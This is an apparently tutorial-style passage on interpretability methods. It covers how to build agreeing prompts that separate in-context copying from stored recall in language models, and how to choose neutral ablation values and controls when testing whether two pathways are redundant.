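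|---|---|---|
| Burgert and colleagues | 91% (bilateral filter) | 61% (6 × 6 shuffle) |
| Jiang and colleagues | 64% (Gaussian blur) | 75% (distortion) |

The studies may have used different trained versions of ConvNeXt and they scored answers differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, Gaussian blur removes more fine detail than the bilateral filter and also weakens edges, so some of the drop in a network's performance under Gaussian blur may come from a loss of shape. However, Burgert and colleagues tried Gaussian blur as an alternative in their comparison of datasets and found broadly the same pattern as with the bilateral filter.

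The SDI also depends on the features used to compute it. The method fits up to 512 dimensions to only 800 images and measures the original separation on those same images. Some of that separation may be accidental, and an alteration that disturbs it would then get a higher SDI without removing anything a classifier could use on new images. Three other measures of separability gave broadly similar trends, which is more reassuring about the formula than about the features. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks, dataset and features they used.

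### Dominance and dependence

As Jiang and colleagues note, a network can prefer texture under conflict and still depend more on shape in ordinary images. It could follow texture whenever the texture is recognisable and use shape only when it isn't. Texture would then determine the output in every conflict, but removing it from an ordinary photograph would not harm classification. In the toy model, too, a pathway could steer the output under conflict without being necessary when the inputs agreed.

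Poor calibration can produce the same disagreement in a simpler network. Suppose that on an ordinary photograph shape contributes $s$ to the margin, texture contributes $t$, and the contributions add. A conflict image preserves a fraction $c_s$ of the shape's strength and $c_t$ of the texture's, while the two suppression methods remove fractions $r_s$ and $r_t$. Texture wins the conflict if $c_t t > c_s s$, and suppressing shape costs more than suppressing texture if $r_s s > r_t t$. Both are true whenever

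$$\frac{c_s}{c_t} < \frac{t}{s} < \frac{r_s}{r_t}.$$

Suppose a network has $s = t = 1$. If the conflict images halve the strength of shape and leave texture intact, texture outweighs shape by 1 to 0.5. If the suppression methods remove 80% of the shape and 50% of the texture, the margin on an ordinary photograph falls from 2 to 1.2 when shape is suppressed and to 1.5 when texture is. A researcher using the conflict images would report a texture bias, and one using suppression would report a reliance on shape, although the network uses both cues equally.

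If the two cues in the conflict images were equally informative about their classes, and the two alterations in the removal test destroyed equal amounts of class information, an additive network would rank shape and texture the same way in both tests. Any remaining disagreement would then be evidence that the network combines its cues in some other way. The existing studies can't settle this, because nobody has yet found a uniquely right scale for matching either the cues or the alterations.

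The removal experiments also altered the photographs and left the networks intact, so they measured dependence on a source of information rather than on a pathway. Blurring a photograph removes fine texture from the input to every component at once. If a network had two separate pathways for texture, blurring could weaken both, so a large loss of accuracy wouldn't show that either was necessary. Ablating one pathway inside the network would leave the texture in the photograph for the other to use. This avoids unfamiliar photographs, but the value that replaces the pathway's output can be just as unfamiliar to the layers that receive it.

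## Building inputs on which both sources agree

The simplest way to make an agreeing input is to take a conflict input and correct the false statement. Only one word changes, so a researcher can directly compare results on the two prompts. But an agreeing prompt doesn't show whether either source could have produced the answer alone, and ablation results are hard to interpret without knowing that. The table below adds prompts for which only one source, or neither, supplies the answer. Tavoria is an invented country, so the model's weights should not encode a capital for it.

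| Condition | Prompt | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Both support Paris | The capital of France is Paris. The capital of France is | Ablations |
| Both support Rome | The capital of Italy is Rome. The capital of Italy is | Ablations, with the answers swapped |
| Prompt supports Rome, weights support Paris | The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is | Conflict test |
| Prompt supports Paris, weights support Rome | The capital of Italy is Paris. The capital of Italy is | Conflict test, with the answers swapped |
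| Weights only | Many people in France like music. The capital of France is | Can recall supply the answer? |
| Prompt only | The capital of Tavoria is Paris. The capital of Tavoria is | Can copying supply the answer? |
| Neither | Many people in Tavoria like music. The capital of Tavoria is | Baseline |

The Italian prompts correct for any general preference between the two cities. Suppose that recall contributes $r$ to the score of the right answer over the wrong one, copying contributes $k$, and the model favours Paris over Rome by $c$ whatever the country, perhaps because Paris is more common in its training text. If the contributions add, the margins of Paris over Rome on the two agreeing prompts are

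$$M_{\text{France}} = r + k + c, \qquad M_{\text{Italy}} = -(r + k) + c.$$

Half the difference between them is $r + k$, because $c$ cancels. A researcher who used only the French prompt would still find a margin of $c$ after ablating both pathways, and might mistake it for a third source. The baseline prompt measures $c$ directly if the invented name has no associations of its own.

### Checking each source alone

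Suppose that ablating the recall pathway on the agreeing prompt about France leaves the answer at "Paris". Recall may be redundant, but it is also possible that the model never stored the capital, or that the ablation missed the components that do the recalling. The weights-only prompt helps separate these cases. If the intact model can't answer it, there was no recall to remove. If the intact model answers correctly but fails after the same ablation, the ablation removed something the model can use. If the model still answers correctly after the ablation, the ablation missed part of the pathway. The prompt-only condition tests the copying pathway in the same way.

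The statement can be removed from a prompt, but the weights are always there, so a prompt-only input needs a question that they can't answer, such as one about an invented country or a private fact. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) uses "My dog's name is Pepper" and a counterpart with the name Rocky in the same token layout. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, blocking attention from the answer position to the name removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt, and only when the block covered layers 23 to 27. The rest reached the answer through intermediate tokens. An ablation that cuts only the direct link from the answer to the stated word could therefore leave part of the copying pathway intact.

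The heads that copy dogs' names may not be the ones that copy cities, so a researcher can instead use real facts that the model fails to recall, such as the book authors that the smaller models could not recall in Fouilhé and colleagues' tests. But a model that never produces the right answer may still score it above a false one. When Fouilhé and colleagues compared only the scores of the true answer and a false one, with no statement in the prompt, every model scored the true answer higher at least half the time on every type of fact. Guessing would give half, so this doesn't prove that the models knew the facts, but it is a reason to check the margin between the two scores as well as the generated answer.

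### Turning conflict prompts into agreeing ones

Campregher and colleagues applied the one-word correction to the "Redefine" prompts from the original conflict experiments, replacing the false answer with the true one in 10,000 prompts each for GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. They wanted to know whether the heads that favour the true answer under conflict suppress only answers that the model represents as false, or copying in general. Strengthening these heads should make the model less likely to repeat a true answer only if they suppress copying in general.

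The intervention, taken from the original experiments, multiplies the heads' attention to the stated answer. It again made about half of GPT-2's answers to the conflict prompts true. On the agreeing prompts, however, GPT-2's share of correct answers fell steadily as the multiplier rose, to below 90% at 5 and below 70% at 10. Pythia-6.9B's share also fell below 70% at 10, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". The heads therefore suppressed copying whether or not the copied answer was true.

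Large multipliers can also damage a model in ways unrelated to copying. At a strength of 100, GPT-2 gave only 70 true answers on the 10,000 conflict prompts. As a control, Campregher and colleagues strengthened randomly chosen heads in the same layers, and GPT-2 mostly kept giving the false answer at strengths up to 10. The control used conflict prompts, so it doesn't rule out some general damage on agreeing prompts. But the share of correct answers on agreeing prompts was already falling at strengths below 5, which fits suppression of copying better than general damage.

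This experiment strengthened attention, whereas an ablation would set its strength to 0. Campregher and colleagues used that setting on GPT-2's conflict prompts and reproduced the drop in true answers that Ortu and colleagues had found. If the heads suppress copying in general, ablating them on an agreeing prompt should leave the right answer at least as probable as before. The strengthening results make this plausible but don't establish it, because the effect of multiplying attention by five doesn't determine the effect of removing it.

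### Hidden third sources

Dotsinski and colleagues noticed that some product names among the cars and computers contain the company's name, but the problem with these prompts is wider. In 62.3% of the prompts for GPT-2, the subject's name contained the right answer, as in "Apple A5 was developed by", so the model could copy the answer even without a statement.

Campregher and colleagues split the conflict prompts by whether they contained such a hint. With the heads at a strength of 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of the prompts with a hint and 23% without one. It gave neither the true nor the false answer on 45% of the prompts without a hint. Much of the apparent success in restoring factual recall therefore came from prompts that didn't require recall. The gap was much smaller for Pythia-6.9B. Strengthening the heads in that model raised the share of true answers on prompts without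 a hint from about 30% to about 40%.

A hint like this would also spoil an ablation experiment. The agreeing prompt "Apple A5 was developed by Apple. Apple A5 was developed by" contains the answer three times. If a researcher ablates recall and blocks attention to the stated answer, the model can still copy "Apple" from either mention of the product. Both pathways would then look redundant, even if neither could back up the other. The model would also pass the weights-only check by copying, so that check wouldn't reveal the problem.

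Searching for the answer inside the subject finds these cases. In a set of capitals it would flag Mexico City and Tunis, whose names overlap with those of their countries. Other hidden sources leave no visible trace in the prompt. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model can complete with "Sweden" because it knows where the author was born or because the name sounds Swedish. They looked for such shortcuts with several tests:

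- To detect guesses from a name, they asked the model to complete "[name] is a common name in the following country:" and checked whether the original answer was among its ten most probable continuations. They did the same for cities.
- To detect guesses from the wording, they replaced the subject with a generic word, as in "It is the capital city of", and checked for the original answer in the same way.
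- To detect lucky guesses, they rephrased the question and required the answer to be among the top three predictions for at least five versions.
- To estimate whether the model could have memorised the fact, they used the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

Saynova and colleagues applied the name and wording tests to 1,209 facts from CounterFact that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier studies had used to study recall. They flagged 510 as possible shortcuts, 335 of them because of the wording alone. None of the 1,209 had the answer in the subject's name, but many of the "Redefine" prompts did, and those also come from CounterFact. Because selections from the same dataset can differ in this way, the tests need to be run on the exact items used in an experiment.

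Averaging over inputs can hide differences in how a model produces its answers. Saynova and colleagues corrupted the model's representation of the subject, then restored its internal states one place at a time to see which brought back the answer. The middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token stood out for facts that GPT-2 XL had probably memorised, but no position stood out for answers based on shortcuts. Results averaged over a mixture of about a third each of memorised facts, shortcuts and guesses looked much like those for memorised facts alone. An ablation study on such a mixture could likewise report one average effect for several different processes.

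Using invented subjects doesn't rule out shortcuts either. GPT-2 XL confidently made "Serok Nuvrome" a citizen of Ukraine. There were also 1,771 confident answers about invented subjects for which the tests found no shortcut, more than half of which named the country or region of an invented capital. Saynova and colleagues suspect that the sound of a town's name suggests a region. "Tavoria" could likewise favour Rome because it sounds vaguely Latin. It's safer to use many invented names and keep those whose baseline margin is close to zero.

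Dropping all flagged items gives a cleaner test, but it can leave few items, and a flag means only that a shortcut is possible. When there are enough items, it is more informative to analyse the flagged and unflagged ones separately, because this shows how much of a result depends on the shortcut.

### Matching length and token positions

Activation patching usually requires the two prompts to line up token by token. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) therefore excludes prompt pairs with different token counts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends replacing the key tokens with similar ones of equal length, such as one landmark with another. Such replacements also keep both prompts close to the kind of text the model normally handles.

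Matching the prompts is useful even for ablations that don't require this alignment. If the weights-only prompt were "The capital of France is", it would be shorter than the agreeing prompt, so a difference in their results might come from length. In the table, the sentence about music has as many words as the one about the capital, with "France" in the same place. The invented country is harder to match because a tokenizer will probably split its name into several tokens. The simplest solution is to choose real countries whose names have the same number of tokens.

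A replacement sentence may also affect the answer, even if it looks irrelevant. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens of text about plant cells between a false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, this raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. When the same text came before the statement, the share was only 41%. In one Ministral-3 model, inserting the text after the statement lowered the share by 39 percentage points. So the researcher should try several replacement sentences and keep any other filler identical and in the same place in every condition.

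The template also affects how strongly a model copies. Campregher and colleagues rewrote GPT-2's conflict prompts so that one or both sentences had the form "Consider [subject]. It was developed by ...". With the heads intact, the model gave the true answer on 45 of 10,000 prompts when both sentences had this form, and on 2,186 when only the first did. Exact repetition seems to favour copying, so an agreeing prompt that repeats a sentence word for word may make recall look less important than it would be in text that rewords the fact.

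### Choosing which items to keep

If the intact model gives the wrong answer, an ablation can't destroy the right one, so it makes sense to keep only items that the model answers correctly on both the agreeing prompt and the weights-only prompt. Ortu and colleagues meant to do this for their 10,000 prompts. They also kept only single-token answers, which makes scores easy to compare but favours common words.

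Keeping only prompts the model answers correctly can introduce hidden sources. The answer appeared in the subject's name in 6,229 of the GPT-2 prompts, but in only 2,855 of those for Pythia-6.9B. Campregher and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 knows fewer facts, so a larger share of the items it gets right need no recall. This may be only part of the explanation, because Dotsinski and colleagues later found that almost half of the GPT-2 prompts didn't meet the selection rule. Even so, a weak model passes the filter mainly on items with an easier route to the answer.

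The filter also makes harmless interventions look harmful. The selected set starts at 100% accuracy because the researcher chose only items the model got right. Suppose a fifth of these items are borderline, meaning the model gets them right only half the time when something irrelevant changes. An ablation that removes nothing relevant but disturbs the model slightly would then lower accuracy to about 90%. Requiring correct answers to several phrasings removes many borderline items. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen components shows how much of the remaining drop comes from selection and general disturbance.

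When an experiment compares models, the filter may keep different facts for each one. Fouilhé and colleagues found that recall of facts not stated in the prompt rose from 13% in the smallest Pythia model they tested to 53% in the largest, averaged over six kinds of fact. The larger model's set would contain many facts that the smaller one can't recall. Using only facts that both models recall makes the comparison fairer but limits the conclusion to well-known facts.

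Very easy items have the opposite problem, since there's little room for the measured result to fall. If only two answers are possible, a margin of $M$ gives the right one a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-M}}.$$

This probability is 99.995% at a margin of 10 and 99.3% at a margin of 5, so an ablation that halved a margin of 10 would hardly change the probability and wouldn't change the answer. Repeating the statement can also push the probability close to its ceiling, at least for copying. When Fouilhé and colleagues gave a false statement twice instead of once, every Pythia model followed it in at least 85% of cases. It's better to measure the margin and include less familiar facts, for which each source alone gives a positive but moderate margin. Harder items are also easier to disturb, so results should be reported across a range of difficulty.

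### Constructed prompts and natural text

Constructed prompts let the researcher change one source and hold almost everything else fixed. But a prompt that repeats a sentence is unlike most ordinary text, and a component that seems unimportant for such a prompt may matter in ordinary text. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, paired claims from a fact-checking site with passages of evidence, most of them retrieved from the web, to make 5,490 pairs. They compared these with artificial datasets, including CounterFact, by asking models to judge each claim with and without the evidence.

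The real passages were longer and expressed more uncertainty, and half took no clear position or weren't sufficient to settle the claim. Supporting evidence contradicted Llama 3.1 8B's own judgement in 58% of the real cases and 97% of the CounterFact cases. Models also responded less strongly to supporting evidence in the real passages. Hagström and colleagues therefore question whether findings from artificial prompts about internal components apply more widely.

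Even 58% is a high rate of conflict, probably because fact-checkers choose disputed claims. Encyclopedia articles or news reports may be better places to find agreeing examples. The researcher still has to ask the model each question without the passage and check that its answer matches the one in the passage. The cases without a conflict in Hagström and colleagues' data don't all show agreement, since the model could also give no verdict on a claim.

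Natural passages may state a fact more than once or imply it through other details, which makes hidden sources more likely. They also rarely have a matching version with a false answer, which makes activation patching harder. A reasonable compromise is to identify the pathways with constructed prompts and then repeat the ablations on natural agreeing examples. If a pathway is redundant on the constructed prompts but necessary on the natural examples, the claim of redundancy holds only for the prompt template.

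### Separate prompts for finding and testing components

A search over many heads will find some that look important by chance. If none of Pythia-1.4b's 384 heads had any effect and their measurement errors were independent, the largest estimate would still average about three standard errors above zero. Measuring the chosen head again on new prompts removes this selection bias.

Yu and colleagues tuned their interventions on only 200 prompts, so nearly all of the prompts in their full set were new. Ortu and colleagues tried four intervention strengths and picked the one that gave the most true answers, and they describe no separate test set in the main text. This probably had little effect on the result, since they had thousands of prompts and only four strengths to choose from. A search over hundreds of heads with a few dozen prompts would be much more likely to overfit.

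The search prompts also need to cover each kind of answer. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found a head that promotes the false answer when the question is about a location and the true answer when it's about a language. Its average effect over the whole dataset was close to zero, so a search on mixed prompts would have missed it. Searching within each category avoids this but leaves fewer prompts per search.

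Splitting the prompts by country, rather than at random, keeps the same country from appearing in both the search and the ablations. This matters because the conflict prompts in Yu and colleagues' dataset came from only 248 countries, and a head that helps with Poland in one prompt will probably help with Poland in another. Splitting by country also gives a more realistic sample size for the agreeing condition, because each country has many false capitals but usually only one true one. With a single template, 248 countries give about 248 agreeing prompts, and using half of the countries for the search leaves only about 124 prompts for the ablations. More templates add prompts but not independent facts, so error estimates should treat all prompts about one country as a group.

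## Choosing what to remove and what to put in its place

After collecting agreeing prompts, the researcher has to decide which part of the network to overwrite and what value to write there. Either choice can make a redundant pathway look necessary or a necessary one look redundant.

### Single heads and sets of components

The smallest convenient unit to remove is a single attention head. Yu and colleagues found that one head can be enough for steering. This is because the researcher can scale the head's output as far as needed, whereas an ablation removes only what the head normally contributes.

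Suppose four heads each carry a quarter of the copying signal, so that $a = +1$ when all four are running. Under the toy model's additive rule, $M = 2a + 2b$, removing one head lowers $a$ to 0.75 and the margin on an agreeing input from 4 to 3.5. Removing all four lowers the margin to 2. Ablating a single head therefore produces only a quarter of the full loss, and even less if the other three heads can take over.

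Removing the whole set at once is the obvious remedy, but a larger set is more likely to include components that both pathways use. If both signals pass through one MLP, ablating it sets $a$ and $b$ to 0, and the margin falls to 0 under all three rules. A researcher who thought the MLP belonged only to pathway A would call A necessary, even in the saturating network, where A is redundant.

Components that serve several functions seem to be common. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) studied a head in Pythia-1.4B that continues sequences, for example by favouring "Tuesday" after "Monday". On ordinary text, continuing sequences accounted for only about 38% of the head's measured benefit to the model's predictions. The head also helped to complete acronyms, copy earlier words and choose numbers larger than an earlier number in the text. Ablating it to test one of these functions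 would damage the others too.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for the heads and MLPs that matter for each of six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models of up to about 4 billion parameters. Zeroing a task's own set of components lowered accuracy on that task only slightly more than zeroing another task's set did. The average difference was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the search method. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six sets shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs.

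Individual MLP neurons were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points. But the important neurons varied so much between prompts that a set of recurring neurons typically included only about 4% of those that mattered on any one prompt.

Leaving shared components out of the ablation doesn't always help. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components in one task's set that weren't in another's, addition lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%. For three other tasks, removing the unshared components did little more damage than removing random ones.

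The single-source prompts from the previous section can be used to check whether the two pathways share components. With the copying components ablated, the model should still be able to answer "Many people in France like music. The capital of France is". With the recall components ablated, it should still be able to copy the stated capital of an invented country. If one of these ablations breaks both abilities, it has removed more than one pathway.

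### Cutting only some connections

A head that both copies and recalls might read "Paris" for one function and "France" for the other. Attention knockout removes one of these connections and leaves the head in place. In each head, a position gives every position it can read a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024), which studies how models combine retrieved text with stored knowledge, writes the intervention as

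$$M_{rc}^{\ell,j} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } j,$$

where $M_{rc}^{\ell,j}$ is here a term in the attention score, not the margin. The weight that position $r$ gives to position $c$ in layer $\ell$ then becomes 0. To cut copying in the running example, the researcher would block attention from the final position to the stated "Paris".

Geva and colleagues introduced this method to study recall. They blocked attention from the last position to the subject in windows of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Doing this in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found a similar effect in layers 10 to 20 of a multilingual model, for prompts in English and in other languages. Blocking a window is safer than blocking a single layer because the same information may also pass between these positions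 in the next layer.

Information may travel indirectly as well as through the direct connection. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) stopped the words around a name from attending to it but left all other connections intact, and the model often failed to copy the name. The surrounding words needed only one or two layers of attention to pick up information critical for copying. Blocking their attention to the name could also make later positions attend less to it. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that information spreads similarly in recall, from the subject to the words that state the relation.

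In the agreeing prompt, the second "France" comes after the stated "Paris", so its vector may contain information from the statement. Blocking attention to this "France" could therefore cut part of the copying pathway along with recall. To remove copying more completely, the researcher can block attention to the stated city from all later positions in every layer.

Even a knockout puts something in place of what it removes. If a head gives "Paris" a weight of 0.8 and the first token 0.2, blocking "Paris" raises the first token's weight to 1. The head now writes five times as much from that token, which may have effects of its own. A useful control is to block connections of another kind in the same layers, as *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) does in studying how models choose between described options.

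### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

When the researcher overwrites a component's output directly, the replacement value is an explicit choice. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, require it to contain no information about the current input. Let $f_A(x, v)$ be the model's output on input $x$ when component $A$ outputs $v$ instead of its usual $A(x)$. An intervention is a total ablation if the ablated model computes

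$$f_A(X, V) \quad \text{with } V \text{ independent of } X.$$

The value $V$ can be constant or random. Four common methods meet this condition:

| Method | Replacement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The network may never have received this value in training |
| Mean | Average of $A(x')$ over a set of reference prompts | Keeps whatever the reference prompts have in common |
| Resample | $A(x')$ from a randomly chosen prompt $x'$ | Adds evidence for the answer to $x'$ |
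| Optimal | The constant that changes the model's output least | Can make an alternative pathway look better than it is |

Adding random noise to $A(x)$ isn't a total ablation because some of the original signal remains. Replacing $A(x)$ with the component's output on a matched prompt isn't one either, because that prompt usually shares most of its words with the original.

The difference between zero and mean ablation is easiest to see by splitting a component's output into its average and its deviation from that average, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does:

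$$A(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

Zero ablation removes both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. If later components rely on $\mu$ for every prompt, zero ablation can destroy the answer even if this component carries no information about which city is right. *Thinking Sparks!* nevertheless uses zero ablation, partly because the practical versions of mean ablation often distinguished poorly between groups of heads.

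Zero could be a good neutral value in a network trained with dropout, which randomly switches components off during training, because the network would have learned to treat zero as missing information. But Li and Janson point out that dropout also encourages redundancy, so the same training could change whether a pathway is necessary or redundant.

A replacement can harm the model through deletion, which removes information that later components need, or through spoofing, which adds misleading information or a combination of signals that the network can't handle. Suppose a model relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. If the researcher deletes that information, the model should give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the component's output from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer, and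 the loss is infinite.

Optimal ablation tries to reduce spoofing by using the constant

$$v^* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_A(X, v), f(X))\big],$$

where $f(X)$ is the intact model's output and $L$ measures the difference between the two outputs. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the value by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in networks, also starts from the mean but minimises the model's prediction loss on the task. No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than $v^*$, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and none of them does better.

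Li and Janson compared the methods on unfinished sentences in which two named people go somewhere and one gives an object to the other. GPT-2 small completes these with the recipient's name. For the median head or MLP, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of the loss from resampling and 33% of the loss from mean ablation. They attribute the rest to spoofing, which would mean that most of the damage from the three older methods came from the replacement value rather than from missing information.

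However, optimal ablation has a disadvantage for testing whether a pathway is redundant. Li and Janson acknowledge that it may bring out mechanisms that the model didn't previously use, especially if several routes lead to the same conclusion. They think this is unlikely to happen often in complex tasks, since redundancy wastes computation. But on agreeing inputs, the researcher is testing for just such a second route. A small loss could mean that the other pathway can supply the answer only with a helpful constant in place. A large loss is more informative, because even the most favourable constant the researcher could find didn't preserve the answer.

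### How much the choice of value changes the result

Recent comparisons of zero and mean ablation range from close agreement to opposite results. When Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation, the drops in accuracy for sets of heads and MLPs had a correlation of 0.97 with the original ones. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of mathematical word problems. Performance on the problems fell by about 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation.

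Getting similar results with two replacement values is weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter if the values are nearly the same. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found correlations of about 0.99 between the results of zero and mean ablation in five models, but only 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2. Mean activations were close to zero in the five models, so the two ablations hardly differed. In GPT-2, mean activations were often further from zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), which damages weights instead of activations, likewise found that replacing weights with their matrix's overall mean gave almost the same results as setting them to zero, because that mean was tiny.

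Bayat Makou and colleagues found a case where the choice of replacement changed the conclusion. They kept small parts of a network and ablated everything else. With resampling, the parts worked slightly better on the kind of input used to find them, and this advantage was statistically significant in every model. It was not significant in any model with mean ablation, and it vanished with zeros. The choice of unit also mattered. In models with at least 410 million parameters, zeroing whole components left accuracy at 35 to 90%, whereas zeroing individual connections left at most 0.5%. In an informal forum post about Gemma-2-2B, zeroing one head cut the activity of a copying-related feature by 57%, while mean ablation of the same head raised it by 7%.

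The replacement value can also affect which components look important. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that some ranking methods did well when the test inserted activations from another input, but not nearly as well when it inserted zeros. The components a researcher picks by patching in a conflict test may therefore not be the ones whose removal matters most.

### Two traps on agreeing inputs

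Independence from the input doesn't guarantee that a replacement is neutral. A vector saved from a single Rome prompt is a constant, so it's formally independent of the test prompt, but it still supports Rome. In the toy model, replacing pathway A's output on an agreeing input can have these results:

| Replacement for A | $a$ | Additive | Saturating | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | +1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
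| Value from a prompt that supports Y | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over prompts that all support X | near +1 | about 4 | about 4 | about 4 |
| Neutral value | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Only the neutral value distinguishes the three networks. The second row amounts to a conflict test. Its margin is 0 under every rule, so pathway A looks necessary even where it's redundant. The ablation in the third row removes almost nothing, which makes A look redundant even where it's necessary.

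The second mistake is easy to make on agreeing inputs, because a dataset may contain many versions of one question. If every reference prompt contains the statement that the capital of France is Paris, the average output of a copying head still promotes Paris. Training an optimal value on those prompts makes the problem worse, because the constant that best preserves the answer is one that promotes it.

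Replacing an activation with a mean can preserve the answer even when the dataset is varied. Li and Janson calculated a separate mean for each token position, and noticed that the mean at the last position of their longest prompt would be that prompt's own activation. They avoided this by pooling the later positions across prompts. Calculating a separate mean for each country would cause the same problem.

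Resampling can combine both problems. Suppose the replacement comes equally often from the agreeing prompts about France and Italy. On the French prompt, half of the draws leave $a = +1$ and the margin at 4, while the other half set $a = -1$ and reduce the margin to 0. The average is 2 under all three rules, so every network looks additive. Drawing from many countries mostly avoids this, but a value from a Polish prompt may raise Warsaw's score. The margin of Paris over Rome wouldn't show that, so the researcher should also record the score of the strongest competitor.

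### Building and checking a neutral value

A reasonable replacement for a copying head's output is its average output on weights-only prompts, which state no capital to copy. The average should cover many countries, because the output on the French prompt alone could contain evidence for Paris. For recall components, the researcher can average over prompts that state capitals for invented countries, using many different cities. In both cases, the prompts should have the same layout as the agreeing prompts, so that each position has a suitable mean.

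If the component writes to the final position, the researcher can calculate what the replacement $v$ adds directly to the margin:

$$d(v) = \frac{(u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Rome}}) \cdot v}{s}.$$

Here $u_{\text{Paris}}$ and $u_{\text{Rome}}$ are the vectors that convert the final stream into the two cities' scores, and $s$ is the factor by which the network rescales the stream. The result should be close to zero compared with the component's usual contribution. This check doesn't measure influence through later components, and it doesn't apply to the MLPs at the subject's position, which affect the answer only through later attention.

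Inserting the replacement value into a prompt where neither source supplies an answer would test its total effect, but a biased value could pass this test because, under the joint rule, the margin on such a prompt is 0 for any $a$.

The paired agreeing prompts give a better test. The researcher puts the same replacement into the French and Italian prompts and adds the two margins of Paris over Rome. In the Italian prompt, $b = -1$. Under all three rules, the sum is 0 if the replacement sets $a = 0$, +4 if it sets $a = +1$, and −4 if it sets $a = -1$. A general preference for Paris shifts the sum, so the researcher should compare it with the intact model's sum.

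This test works only if the replacement is the same in both prompts. A replacement that supported Rome in the French prompt and Paris in the Italian one would make both margins 0, and the errors would cancel. Li and Janson's independence condition rules out that case.

### Control ablations

A value can favour neither city and still disrupt the network, for example because later layers have never received anything like it. The random ablations suggested in the previous section measure this disruption too. Li and Subramani matched their random components to the tested set in number and type, and calculated

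$$\frac{\text{accuracy with random set ablated} - \text{accuracy with tested set ablated}}{\text{accuracy of intact model}}.$$

If a model scores 100% intact, 90% after the random ablation and 30% after the tested ablation, the difference between the two ablations is 0.6. The researcher can calculate the same difference using margins.

The random components should also match the tested ones in layer and in the size of the output they add to the residual stream. Many heads add little on a given prompt, so comparing against them can make the tested heads look too important. When the study of syntactic agreement used mean ablation, removing the selected units lowered performance by 7.88% on average, but removing random units lowered it by 5.82%. The contrast was much clearer for the five mathematical heads in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing them lowered performance on the word problems by 41%,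 compared with about 6% for random heads.

The researcher also needs to run the ablated model on unrelated text, because an ablation can do more damage than removing a random set of components without being specific to the task. Removing Li and Subramani's sets of heads and MLPs usually did more damage than removing random sets, but it harmed unrelated tasks about as much as the tasks they were chosen for. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* found a drop of only about 1% on a group of general tasks after removing the mathematical heads. For a copying pathway, the unrelated text should contain few repeated names or phrases, since the ablation should make those harder to predict.

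The last control is to repeat the experiment with a second replacement value that differs clearly from the first. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), for example, treats zero ablation as a harsher check on results from mean ablation. When Gould and colleagues switched from means to resampling, the share of the head's direct benefit that came from continuing sequences fell only from 38% to 33%. If the two values lead to different conclusions and only one passes the neutrality checks, that one may support an answer. If both pass, the researcher should report both results and leave open whether the pathway is necessary.

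## Removing one pathway, the other, and both

With a neutral value for each pathway, the researcher can run every agreeing prompt four times: with the network intact, without pathway A, without pathway B, and without both. Call the four margins $M$, $M_{-A}$, $M_{-B}$ and $M_{-AB}$. The drops from the intact margin are

$$D_A = M - M_{-A}, \qquad D_B = M - M_{-B}, \qquad D_{AB} = M - M_{-AB},$$

and the interaction is the difference between the joint drop and the sum of the single drops:

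$$I = D_{AB} - D_A - D_B.$$

### Reading the four runs

The three toy rules give the following results on an agreeing input, where both signals are +1:

| Rule | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | $D_A$ | $D_B$ | $D_{AB}$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Saturating | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Joint | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

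The interaction is positive under the saturating rule because each pathway compensates for the loss of the other until both are removed. It is negative under the joint rule because removing either pathway eliminates the whole margin, so the sum of the single drops counts the same loss twice.

Another way to write the interaction is

$$I = (D_{AB} - D_B) - D_A.$$

The bracketed term is the drop in performance from removing A when B has already been removed. The interaction therefore measures how much more A matters when B is missing, and swapping A and B gives the same number.

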